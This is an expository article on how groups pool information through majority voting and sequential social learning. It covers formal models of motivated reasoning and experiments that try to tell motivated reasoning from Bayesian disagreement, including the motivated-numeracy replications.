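# Motivated reasoning and information aggregation: majority voting and sequential social learning

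## How groups pool information by voting and by watching one another

Information aggregation is the pooling of evidence spread among the members of a group. A jury or an electorate may together hold enough evidence to settle a question that no member could settle alone, and how much of that evidence counts depends on how the group decides. Economists and political scientists mostly study this with two models. In majority voting, people vote at the same time and the majority wins. The central result of this model is the Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to a 1785 work by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. In sequential social learning, people choose one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones did. Both models originally assumed that people weigh evidence without error. Motivated reasoning, which means forming beliefs as a compromise between accuracy and what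 one would like to be true, is a later addition, and its effects are hard to follow without knowing how the models behave in its absence.

Both models start with an unknown fact, called the state, which is equally likely to be A or B. Each person sees a private signal, a or b, which points to the true state with probability p. This probability is the signal's accuracy, and it lies strictly between one half and 1. Information aggregates if the probability that the group decides correctly approaches 1 as the group grows.

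### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability p of being right, p is greater than one half, and voters err independently, meaning that, given which option is correct, one voter's mistake does not change the probability that another is mistaken. Condorcet's theorem is that, under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, list two further premises of the classical result. Voters have a common interest in the correct answer, and they vote sincerely, each for the option her own signal favours.

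With an odd number n of voters, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k voters who are right. At p = 0.6 one voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 voters about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 voters about 98 per cent. The improvement comes from the law of large numbers. Among 101 voters the expected number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 4.9, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of more than two standard deviations.

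Adding voters two at a time also shows the gain. Two newcomers change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. Such a majority is right with probability p. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong decision with probability proportional to (1 − p)p² and overturn a right one with probability proportional to p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger exactly when p exceeds one half.

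This result depends heavily on each voter being right more often than not and on voters judging independently. If p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is right only about 2 per cent of the time. If all 101 voters take their opinion from one newspaper that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is also right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than a single voter.

### Reasoning as if one's vote decided

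The theorem takes for granted that people vote as their signals point. Whether they should is a question about beliefs, and for that one needs Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A Bayesian agent is someone who follows it exactly and has no wish about the answer. After seeing signal a, such a person assigns state A the probability

½p / (½p + ½(1 − p)) = p.

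The numerator is the chance that the state is A and the signal is a, and the denominator is the overall chance of seeing a. Odds are often easier to work with. Each a signal multiplies the odds on A by p/(1 − p), which is 1.5 when p = 0.6, and each b signal divides them by the same number. Two a signals give odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of about 69 per cent. One of each brings the odds back to even, so only the difference between the number of a signals and the number of b signals matters.

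A voter who only wants the group to get the answer right should vote as if she knew that the others had split evenly. Her vote is pivotal, meaning that it affects the outcome, only when the other votes are tied. She therefore loses nothing by ignoring every other case, even if she thinks a tie is unlikely.

If signals are equally accurate in both states and the others vote sincerely, a tie among the others implies that they received as many a signals as b signals. These cancel, so a voter who supposes a tie should still vote according to her own signal. In this special case, sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, pointed out that most proofs of the theorem had assumed sincere voting without saying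 so. In the model they analysed, sincere voting by everyone is not an equilibrium, even though all the voters want the same thing.

A small jury shows how this can happen. Let A be guilt and B innocence, and suppose that a juror's private impression is correct for 80 per cent of guilty defendants but only 60 per cent of innocent ones. (When accuracy differs between the states, q_A and q_B stand for the two values, here 0.8 and 0.6.) A juror with an impression of guilt has odds of 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1, in favour of guilt. Suppose there are five jurors and the other four, voting sincerely, have split two against two. Each opposed pair of impressions has a probability proportional to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if the defendant is guilty and to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if he is innocent, so each pair multiplies the odds on guilt by two thirds. Two pairs bring the odds from 2 down to 8/9, so the juror should vote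 to acquit despite having an impression of guilt.

With three jurors, the other two form only one opposed pair, so the odds stay at 4 to 3 for guilt and a juror still has reason to vote sincerely. With 101 jurors, the others form fifty pairs, and the odds favor innocence by more than 300 million to one. This is because an even split is much less likely if the defendant is guilty, when four in five impressions should point to guilt, than if the defendant is innocent, when three in five should point to innocence.

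This does not mean that everybody should acquit, because if all the jurors with an impression of guilt did so, a tie would no longer mean what it did under sincere voting. Austen-Smith and Banks concluded that rational choice did not yet provide a satisfactory foundation for the claim that majorities always do better than individuals.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, showed that wherever Condorcet's result holds for sincere voters, it also holds in some equilibrium among strategic voters. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same payoff, in this case 1 if the group is right and 0 if it is wrong. The combination of strategies with the highest expected payoff must be an equilibrium, because if a player could gain by departing from it, her departure would raise everyone's payoff, and the combination would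 not have been the best. Sincere voting is one of the available combinations, so this equilibrium does at least as well.

In the jury of 101, the strategic equilibrium is much more accurate than sincere voting. Acharya, Park and Zaidman (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and Information Aggregation*, derive an equilibrium formula that covers this case. Jurors with an impression of innocence always acquit, and those with an impression of guilt vote to convict about 84 per cent of the time. Each juror is then right about two-thirds of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. Sincere jurors would be right 80 per cent of the time when the defendant is guilty and 60 per cent when the defendant is innocent. If guilt and innocence are equally likely, strategic voting reduces the chance of a wrong verdict from about 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

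McLennan's theorem guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that a group will reach it. It is also an equilibrium for every juror to vote to acquit regardless of the evidence, because no single vote can then change the outcome and no juror gains by changing hers. The proof also requires voters to judge their prospects by the correct probabilities. Acharya and colleagues note that it does not carry over to people who depart from Bayes' rule.

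The conflict between sincere and strategic voting is less general than it first looked. *Sincere voting in large elections* (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) adds voters who receive no information in favour of either alternative, and this reverses the finding of Austen-Smith and Banks. The intuition is that a voter with no signal can rely only on what a tie would imply. Such voters lean towards whichever alternative a tie favours, and their votes change what a tie implies until it favours neither. An informed voter then relies on her own signal again.

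### Choosing one after another

People choosing a restaurant, a medical treatment or a crop can often copy each other, unlike people who vote simultaneously. Two papers independently modelled the consequences. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, considered people who decide in turn whether to adopt or reject some behaviour. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, introduced the problem with an example of two neighbouring restaurants, which later writers have often used.

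Customers arrive one at a time. Each has a private signal about which restaurant, A or B, is better, and sees where earlier customers went but not why. The first customer has only her signal, so she follows it, and later customers can infer her signal from her choice. If she chooses A and the second customer's signal also favors A, he chooses A too. If his signal favors B, the two signals cancel and he is indifferent. We assume that indifferent customers follow their own signals, so he chooses B. His choice therefore reveals his signal as well.

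Suppose the third customer sees that both predecessors chose A. She infers two a signals, a lead of two. Even if her own signal is b, the balance still favours A by one signal, so she goes to A whatever her signal is, and her choice reveals nothing about it. The fourth customer can therefore infer only the same two signals and is in the same position, as is everyone after him. This is a cascade, in which people from some point on choose the same action whatever their private signals are. If the first two customers had gone to different restaurants, the lead would have been zero and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

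Cascades begin quickly and are often wrong. At p = 0.6, the first two customers agree 52 per cent of the time, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten customers is below 3 per cent. In 16 per cent of cases, the first two customers both have misleading signals and everyone follows them to the worse restaurant. With an unlimited queue, the cascade ends up at the better restaurant only about 69 per cent of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues let indifferent people toss a coin, so the second choice reveals less about that customer's signal and the figure falls to about 63 per cent. A majority of 101 sincere voters with the same signals would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

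In Banerjee's example, customers know beforehand that restaurant A is better than restaurant B with probability 51 per cent. Of a hundred customers, 99 have signals favouring B, but the one with a signal for A happens to arrive first and chooses A. The second customer's signal for B cancels hers, so he relies on the prior odds and also chooses A. Everyone else does the same, though the hundred signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better. Each customer does the best she can for herself, but by following the others she conceals her signal from the people behind her. Banerjee calls this harm to others the herd externality.

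The loss arises because later customers see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If they could see all the earlier signals, the evidence would keep accumulating and the queue would settle on the better restaurant. As another remedy, Banerjee considers stopping the first few people from watching each other. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of thirty years of this work, mentions an arrangement with a similar aim in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court. According to the Talmud, its judges voted from most junior to most senior, so that the juniors could not simply defer.

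Because a cascade stops evidence from accumulating, it stays fragile however long it lasts. A million customers may have chosen restaurant A on the basis of two signals. If one more signal of ordinary accuracy becomes public and favours B, A's lead falls to one. The next customer with signal b is then indifferent and goes to B, which breaks the cascade. The 1992 paper used this to explain fads and suggested tonsillectomy as an example. Surgeons performed the operation routinely for decades without controlled studies to support it, and at one time performed it six times as often in New England as in Sweden. Cascades would produce that kind of pattern, but so could doctors who had learned from the same teachers, even if none of them copied a colleague.

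Whether errors can last depends on the strongest signals that people can receive. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how sure any one of them can make a person, as with the a and b signals here. They are unbounded if somebody occasionally receives one strong enough to outweigh any given amount of evidence from others. Smith and Sørensen (1996) showed in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* that wrong herds can last only when signals are bounded.

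In both models, a careful Bayesian sometimes sets her own signal aside. A juror may vote to acquit a defendant she privately thought guilty, and a customer may pass up the restaurant her own evidence favoured. Motivated reasoning can distort these decisions in different ways. Someone who wants her own signal to be right would be slower to set it aside, while a juror who wants the defendant to be guilty, whatever her signal, would make a different kind of error.

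## Turning motivated reasoning into a formula

A juror who hopes the defendant is guilty usually also wants to reach the right verdict. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, called the wish to reach a particular conclusion a directional goal, and the wish to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, an accuracy goal. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still define motivated reasoning much as Kunda did, as a greater likelihood of arriving at the conclusions one wants.

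Kunda argues that directional goals work through ordinary thinking. For example, people who want to believe they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures, without noticing that their search was one-sided. But they try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and when they cannot, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. Accuracy goals can make people more careful. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people to judge guilt in a simulated murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their beliefs relied less on the evidence they saw first.

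An older idea, cognitive dissonance, explains why people have directional goals. Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with their behaviour or other attitudes, and that they try to reduce it. A smoker who hears that smoking is harmful can quit or find reasons to doubt the evidence.

A formula for motivated reasoning therefore has to give both goals some influence. If Kunda is right about the limits of wishful thinking, the formula should also have people accept an unwelcome conclusion when the evidence for it is strong.

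### A weighted average of two beliefs

Acharya and colleagues model motivated reasoning as a way of reducing dissonance. A person is drawn both to the belief that the evidence supports and to the belief she would like to hold, and she settles on whatever belief minimizes her total discomfort.

- P is the belief of a Bayesian agent with the same evidence.
- Z is the event that the person would like to be true, for example that the state is A.
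- P_Z is the belief she would like to hold. It is usually the Bayesian belief of someone who has the same evidence and also knows that Z is true.
- w is the weight on motivation, between 0 and 1, and 1 − w is the weight on accuracy.
- P̂, read "P-hat", is the belief she ends up with.

With only two states, a single number describes each belief. Let x be the Bayesian probability of A, d the probability she would like A to have, and y the probability she finally gives it. She chooses y to make

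w(y − d)² + (1 − w)(y − x)²

as small as possible. The squares make large departures from either belief disproportionately uncomfortable. Setting the derivative with respect to y to zero gives w(y − d) + (1 − w)(y − x) = 0, and therefore

y = wd + (1 − w)x.

The result holds for beliefs about any number of possibilities. If f, f_Z and h are the densities of the Bayesian, desired and final beliefs, expanding the squares turns the weighted sum of squared distances into

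‖h − [w f_Z + (1 − w) f]‖² + w(1 − w)‖f_Z − f‖².

The second term does not depend on h, and the first is zero exactly when h equals the expression in square brackets. An average of two probability distributions is itself a probability distribution, so this solution is always available. Hence

P̂ = wP_Z + (1 − w)P.

Suppose that the evidence gives A a probability of 0.7 and that w is 0.3. A person who wants A to be true would like to give it probability 1, so she believes it with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. A person who wants B to be true would like to give A probability 0, so he believes A with probability 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A Bayesian and the person who wants A would both choose A, but the person who wants B would choose B.

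Someone who wants B never gives A a probability above 1 − w, however strong the evidence. At w = 0.3 the maximum is 0.7, and he thinks A more likely than B once the Bayesian probability of A passes about 0.71. At w = 0.5 the maximum is 0.5, so even conclusive evidence for A would not make him think A more likely than B. At higher weights he thinks B more likely whatever the evidence. The rule is therefore consistent with Kunda's limit on wishful thinking only when w is below 0.5, and even then no amount of evidence removes the distortion completely.

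Other researchers have measured dissonance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions R and S, it is the sum of R × log(R/S) over all possibilities. Acharya and colleagues prefer squared distance for two reasons. First, KL divergence is infinite when a possibility has positive probability under R but zero probability under S, which can easily happen when a person would like to be certain of something. Second, KL divergence is based on maximum-likelihood estimation, which makes it sensitive to measurement errors and to mistaken assumptions about how the data arose.

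Whether the penalty becomes infinite depends on the direction of measurement, because the divergence of R from S differs from that of S from R. If R is the final belief and S the desired one, any doubt about a conclusion one would like to be certain of carries an infinite penalty, so the slightest motivation produces complete certainty. If S is the final belief instead, the penalty can stay finite, and minimising the weighted sum of the divergences of P_Z and P from the final belief gives wP_Z + (1 − w)P again. The weighted average therefore does not depend on using squared distance.

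### Tilting the prior

In the work of the political scientist Andrew Little, the wish has the same effect as a biased starting point. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, supposed that a person settles on the conclusion θ that maximises

log f(θ | s) + v(θ),

where f(θ | s) is the Bayesian probability or density of θ given the evidence s, and v(θ) is the value the person places on believing θ. By Bayes' rule, log f(θ | s) is the log of the prior plus the log of the likelihood, minus a constant. Adding v to this sum is the same as adding it to the log of the prior. The person therefore reaches the conclusion that a Bayesian would find most probable after starting with a prior multiplied by e^v and rescaled. With A at 0.7, the odds on A are 7 to 3, and the person concludes B only if v(B) exceeds v(A) by more than log(7/3), or about 0.85.

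Tilting the prior can lead to a different choice from averaging the wish into the final belief, even when the wish has the same weight. When the wish acted on his belief after the evidence, the man who wants B, with w = 0.3, gave A a probability of 0.49 and chose B. If the wish acts on his prior instead, through the same weighted average, he starts by giving A a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. The evidence multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, which raises the probability to about 0.56, and he chooses A.

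The gap grows as evidence accumulates. If the evidence would put a Bayesian at 0.99, the tilted prior leads to 0.98 and the weighted average to 0.69. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, note that people whose motives affect only their priors will converge if they receive enough information. So tilted priors fit Kunda's limit better than the weighted average does. They are also very hard to detect, since a person with a tilted prior responds to new evidence exactly as a Bayesian with that prior would.

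Convergence to the truth requires a person's preference for an answer to affect her beliefs only once. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood times a motivated term, as if she had received an extra signal for the answer she prefers. With one piece of evidence, this is equivalent to a tilted prior. But if she adds an imaginary signal every time a real one arrives, the bias accumulates. Suppose that signals are 60 per cent accurate, the state is A and she wants B. Each real signal then raises the log odds on A by about 0.08 on average. An imaginary signal that divides the odds by just 1.09 each time outweighs this, so in the long run she becomes convinced of B.

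The weight on the wish can also depend on how much a person knows. In one case that Little, Schnakenberg and Turner (2021), in *Motivated reasoning and democratic accountability*, worked out, a voter estimates a politician's quality and would like the estimate to match how much he likes the politician. His best conclusion is a weighted average of the Bayesian estimate and the value he would like. The weight on the latter is

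2δσ² / (1 + 2δσ²),

where δ is the strength of the directional motive and σ² is the variance of the Bayesian belief, a measure of uncertainty. With δ = 0.5, the weight is 0.5 when the variance is 1 and 0.2 when the variance is 0.25. This resembles the rule of Acharya and colleagues, except that the wish loses influence as the voter learns more.

Little's 2019 paper examines how a wish about one thing can also distort beliefs about others. In his example, a newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office. A reader who likes her may conclude that the newspaper is biased, though he doesn't otherwise care whether it is, because its bias would make her innocence more plausible.

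The weighted average has the same effect. Suppose the politician is equally likely to be honest or corrupt, the newspaper is equally likely to be fair or biased, and the two are independent. The accusation appears if she is corrupt or the newspaper is biased. After seeing it, a Bayesian believes with probability one third that she is honest and with probability two thirds that the newspaper is biased. If she is honest, the newspaper must be biased, so the reader's wish that she be honest raises both probabilities, to 0.53 and 0.77 when w = 0.3. Similarly, a juror who wants the defendant to be guilty will expect more of the other jurors to have formed an impression of guilt. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) goes further and lets preferences distort people's choice between competing models of how their evidence arose.

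### Rejecting unwelcome evidence from others

*Too Much Information & The Death of Consensus* (Cremin, 2024) adapts Little's approach to people who choose in sequence. Some are Bayesian, some want A to be true and some want B. Each person forms a social belief, which is the probability they assign to a state based only on what others did, before adding their own signal. Their wishes affect only this social belief. Cremin assumes that people treat their private signals correctly, and cites an experiment in which participants updated correctly on a ball they had drawn from a jar themselves but not on information from another participant.

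The rule has two parameters. The first, s, is the weight that the desired state has in the prior, so a person who wants B starts by giving A a probability of (1 − s)/2. If x is the Bayesian social belief in A, his own social belief becomes

(1 − s)x / (1 + s − 2sx).

The second parameter, R, is a threshold for uncongenial evidence, which is evidence against the state he would like to be true. If x exceeds R, he ignores what the others did and sets his social belief to 0.5. With s = 0.2 and R = 0.8, he turns a social belief of 0.7 into about 0.61 and one of 0.8 into about 0.73. A social belief of 0.9 is above the threshold, so it becomes 0.5.

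He then chooses A if his social belief in A and the probability his private signal gives A add up to at least 1. Suppose his signal is b, with an accuracy of 0.6, so on its own it gives A a probability of 0.4. At a social belief of 0.7 or 0.8 he still chooses A, but at 0.9 the stronger evidence for A leads him to choose B. The table compares the beliefs in A that the rules produce for a person who wants B.

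| Bayesian belief in A | Weighted average, w = 0.3 | Tilted prior, starting at 0.35 | Tilted prior with rejection, s = 0.2, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Rejection is hard to reconcile with Kunda's view that people give way to strong arguments, but it is more plausible as a way of avoiding information. Cremin mentions an admirer of the actor Jimmy Stewart who would close a magazine if she glimpsed a phrase such as "FBI informant" in a profile of him. Someone might likewise glance at friends' posts online and log off when they look like bad news. A sudden cut-off at R is unrealistic, but Cremin reports the same results when people reject uncongenial evidence with a probability that rises with its strength.

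The rule can also make people reject evidence when accepting it would please them more. Suppose that someone wants B, with s = 0.8 and R = 0.7, and the social belief in A is 0.75. If he rejects the evidence, his belief in A is 0.5. If he accepts it, his belief in A is only 0.25, because his prior is so strongly tilted. Cremin points out this oddity and removes it by raising the threshold to (1 + s)/2 whenever R is lower. The results also hold with this change.

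### Misreading evidence against a current belief

Confirmatory bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as supporting what one already believes, whether or not one likes that belief. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled it with a person who initially thinks two states equally likely and receives signals one at a time. Whenever a signal contradicts the state she currently thinks more likely, she misreads it as support with fixed probability m. She is unaware of this and applies Bayes' rule to the signals she thinks she saw.

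Suppose signals have an accuracy of 0.7 and *m* is 0.3. After one *a* signal, a motivated reasoner assigns probability 0.7 to *A*, as a Bayesian would, whichever state she would like to be true. If the next signal is *b*, a Bayesian returns to 0.5. With probability *m*, the motivated reasoner instead counts it as a second *a* and moves up to 0.84. Otherwise, she also returns to 0.5.

Her confidence can then be too high or too low, depending on the order of the signals. Suppose she perceives three a signals followed by two b signals. She believes A with probability 0.7, but an observer who knew about her bias would give A only about 0.51, because her second and third signals could really have been b. If she perceives the two b signals first, she still ends at 0.7, but the observer would give A about 0.78, because she leaned towards B early on and may have missed some evidence for A. Rabin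 and Schrag find that people are overconfident on average, since they have usually held their current belief for most of the time they were gathering evidence.

More evidence does not always correct the error. If the state is B but she believes A, 30 per cent of her signals are genuine a signals, and she misreads another 21 per cent as a. So she reads 51 per cent of her signals as support for A, and her mistaken belief tends to grow stronger. With some probability she never recovers. A Bayesian with the same unlimited supply of signals would eventually become almost certain of B.

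Acharya and colleagues list this model among formalisations of motivated reasoning, but it has no term for what people want to be true. Suppose a patient dreads a serious illness and has come to think that she probably has it. Confirmatory bias would make her misread reassuring test results as alarming, whereas motivated reasoning would make her discount the alarming ones. The two biases push in the same direction only when people already believe what they want to be true.

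### Wanting one's signal to be right or wanting an answer to be true

The weighted average works for any wish, so a modeler must specify what people want. In their models of voting and sequential choice, Acharya and colleagues assume that each person wants her own signal to be right. Someone who sees a wants the state to be A, someone who sees b wants it to be B, and nobody has a preference before the signals arrive. In Cremin's model, each motivated person wants a particular state to be true, regardless of her signal.

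The two assumptions have the same effect on people whose signals favour the answer they want. With signals of accuracy 0.6 and w = 0.3, a juror who sees a and wants A believes A with probability 0.72 under either assumption. The assumptions differ when she sees b, after which a Bayesian would believe A with probability 0.4. If she wants her signal to be right, she exaggerates her evidence and her belief in A falls to 0.28. If she wants the state to be A, her belief in A rises to 0.58, so she considers A more likely even though her evidence favours B.

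The difference matters even more in a large group. When people want their own signals to be right and the signals are 60 per cent accurate, about 60 per cent of them want the state that is actually true, whichever it is. When people want a fixed state, their wishes need not depend on which state is true. If 60 per cent of jurors want the defendant to be guilty, they want it just as much when he is innocent.

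One can object that wanting one's own signal to be right is closer to overconfidence than to motivated reasoning. After one signal of accuracy 0.6, the juror who believes it with probability 0.72 holds the same belief as a juror who has no such wish but thinks the signal's accuracy is 0.72.

The two jurors respond differently to evidence from other people. Suppose each sees a and then learns that three others saw b. A Bayesian would give A a probability of about 0.31. The motivated juror gives it 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.31, or about 0.52, and still favours A. The overconfident juror gives it about 0.43 and changes her mind. As more b signals arrive, the overconfident juror's belief in A approaches zero, but the motivated juror's never falls below 0.3.

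Motivated and overconfident people are harder to tell apart by their choices alone. A juror who overrated her signal's accuracy at 0.78 instead of 0.72 would hold out against three contrary signals and yield to four, just as the motivated juror does. Once w reaches one half, the motivated person follows her own signal against any number of others, which an overconfident person would do only if she thought her signal infallible. The objection therefore has some force about behaviour, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a model in which people misjudge the quality of one another's information gives similar results.

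They call this reasoning motivated because it reduces dissonance. A person whose evidence pointed to A feels uncomfortable concluding B, and she reduces the discomfort by moving her belief back towards A. This fits Kunda's definition of motivation, which covers any wish about the outcome of reasoning. It differs psychologically from overconfidence because the person may know exactly how accurate her signal is and still be reluctant to give it up.

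How convincing this is depends on what the signal represents. A doctor who has diagnosed a patient has some pride invested in the diagnosis and would plausibly feel uncomfortable hearing that colleagues disagree. A diner who has read one review of a restaurant has little reason to care whether the review was right. If she still trusts it over the crowd at the restaurant next door, overconfidence seems the simpler explanation.

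## Telling motivated reasoning from Bayesian disagreement

Two people who want only the truth can read the same evidence, follow Bayes' rule exactly, and still disagree, so disagreement need not come from either motivated reasoning or overconfidence.

Suppose Anna and Ben each give a probability of 0.5 to the claim that a new law reduces crime. Both then read a study which concludes that it does. Anna thinks such studies are right 80 per cent of the time, so she moves to 0.8. Ben moves only to 0.56. He may trust the study less than Anna does. If he thinks such studies are right 56 per cent of the time, Bayes' rule gives 0.56. Or he may trust it as much as she does but want the law to fail. With a weight on motivation of w = 0.3, the weighted average also gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If nobody had recorded his initial belief, he could also be a Bayesian who trusted the study as much as Anna but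 started at about 0.24.

This is an identification problem, because different processes produce the same data. Asking for Ben's prior rules out the last explanation. Ruling out the first requires knowing how reliable he thinks the study is, and his answer may not settle the matter. He may distrust the study because he dislikes its conclusion, just as the reader in Little's example decides that a newspaper is biased.

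More evidence helps only a little in telling the two apart. After five independent studies in favour of the law, the distrustful Bayesian would be at 0.77 and the motivated Ben at 0.70, the highest he can go. But a Bayesian can get stuck at 0.70 too. Suppose he thinks there is a 3 in 7 chance that researchers in this field would report success whatever the truth, and that otherwise they always get it right. Then the first favourable study puts him at 1/(1 + 3/7) = 0.7, and he is still there after a hundred.

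### The case of climate change

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most of the evidence on climate opinion can't be used to tell motivated reasoning from Bayesian disagreement. They imagine a sceptic who reads a scientific report on human-caused warming and a newspaper article about the "great climate hoax", and finds the article more convincing. She may be protecting her scepticism, but someone who wanted only to be accurate would reach the same belief if they distrusted scientists and trusted the newspaper.

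In one experiment, Toby Bolsen and James Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus. The message increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. The knowledgeable Republicans may have been defending their position, or they may have trusted climate scientists less to begin with.

People who become less convinced of a claim after seeing evidence for it may still be Bayesian. In another experiment, Republicans read one of eight messages in which a former congressman called for government action on climate change, and three of the messages reduced their support for such action. A listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposing interests has reason to do the opposite of what the speaker advises. If Ben thought a source was right only 40 per cent of the time, its support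 for a claim would lower his probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.4.

Druckman and McGrath conclude that motivated reasoning is difficult to identify, not that it is rare. Whether a sceptic is engaged in motivated reasoning or distrusts the source affects how she can be persuaded. A source that meets her standards could change her mind if distrust is the obstacle, but it will not help while she is motivated to protect her conclusion.

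Their argument also shows that the Bayesian account is hard to refute, because it can fit almost any single reaction if researchers are free to choose the priors and levels of trust. A useful test needs a situation in which Bayes' rule gives the same prediction for everyone, or at least a prediction that researchers can calculate.

Even such a test would miss a wish that affects only a person's prior. Little analyzed this problem formally in a 2025 article in *Political Behavior*, and Little and Nunnari build on that work. An experiment could detect a wish only if the wish changes how people handle new information, for instance by making them ignore bad news about their party.

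### Messages from which a Bayesian learns nothing

The economist Michael Thaler devised a test of this kind for *The Fake News Effect*. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers. For example, he told participants that the US murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked them for the rate in 2016. Each participant gave her median guess, the number she thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then saw a message that the answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. The message came from either "True News", which is always right, or "Fake News", which is always wrong, and she had to estimate the chance that it came from True News.

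Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above her guess, and she gave that a probability of one half. Fake News sends it if the answer is below her guess, which is equally likely. Both sources are therefore equally likely to send the message, so it should not change her estimate of which source sent it. Her prior about crime makes no difference, because her guess already reflects it.

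Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Mechanical Turk, an online labour marketplace, and kept the 987 Americans who passed his attention checks. Nine questions were on politicised topics, including crime, climate change, refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination. Participants who preferred one party rated messages that suited it 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News than messages that suited the other party (standard error 0.6 points). Their ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between. The gap was wider among stronger partisans and statistically clear on eight of the nine topics. A replication a year later, with the main hypotheses preregistered, confirmed the results.

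On political topics, participants even trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News. This makes sense if their wishes had contributed to the errors in their original guesses. Someone whose guess was too high was more likely to want a high answer, and the false message told her that the answer was even higher.

When Thaler let half of the participants guess again, they followed messages that suited their party more readily than messages that did not. This suggests that they believed their guesses and weren't just showing support for their party. If they had only been showing support, their first guesses would already have been as partisan as they liked, and they would have had no reason to make their second guesses more partisan.

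It is harder to rule out that people guessed hastily at first and thought again after any message, and that their second thoughts happened to favour their party. Thaler found that they spent about as long on uncongenial messages (14.8 seconds) as on congenial ones (14.6 seconds). This makes it unlikely that they put more effort into one kind of message than the other, but equal effort could still have brought to mind more thoughts that favoured their party.

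### The same numbers about guns and skin cream

Another approach is to give everyone the same numbers and change only what the numbers describe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of a fictional study and asked which conclusion the results supported. Some were told that the study tested a skin cream, and others that it compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

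*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of data that are easy to misread. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. The data favour gun control, because crime rose in 75 per cent of the cities with it and 84 per cent of the others. Gun control looks harmful, however, to a reader who focuses on the 223 cities where crime rose. In the original experiment, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer.

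People with higher numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers, did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited a participant's politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate partisans were 45 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it conflicted with them. Among less numerate partisans, the gap was 25 points. They explain this by proposing that numerate people work through the figures when the obvious reading is unwelcome, and otherwise accept that reading.

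This design solves only part of the identification problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) point out in *Bayesian or biased?* that a result that conflicts with people's politics usually also contradicts their specific beliefs about the topic. So a supporter of gun control who believes it works, and who wants only to be accurate, has good reason to double-check a table that seems to show it failing. If she is numerate, she is also more likely to find the mistake.

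The numeracy result has not held up well in replications. Ballarini and Sloman reported in 2017 that they had failed to replicate it. In *Key Insight* (2017), a reply from the original researchers' side, the Cultural Cognition Project asked whether Ballarini and Sloman's study was a convincing replication. Persson and colleagues did not reproduce the result either in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), although Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand class that paper's findings as mixed in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023).

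The original team had suggested that replications failed because they used small convenience samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, after confirming with one of the original authors that this would address the criticism. They kept the original numbers and used five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxation. More numerate participants did better by nearly the same amount whether or not the right answer suited their politics. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original one. Having a right answer that suited their politics raised accuracy by 19 points among the less numerate and by 2 points among the more numerate, though the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

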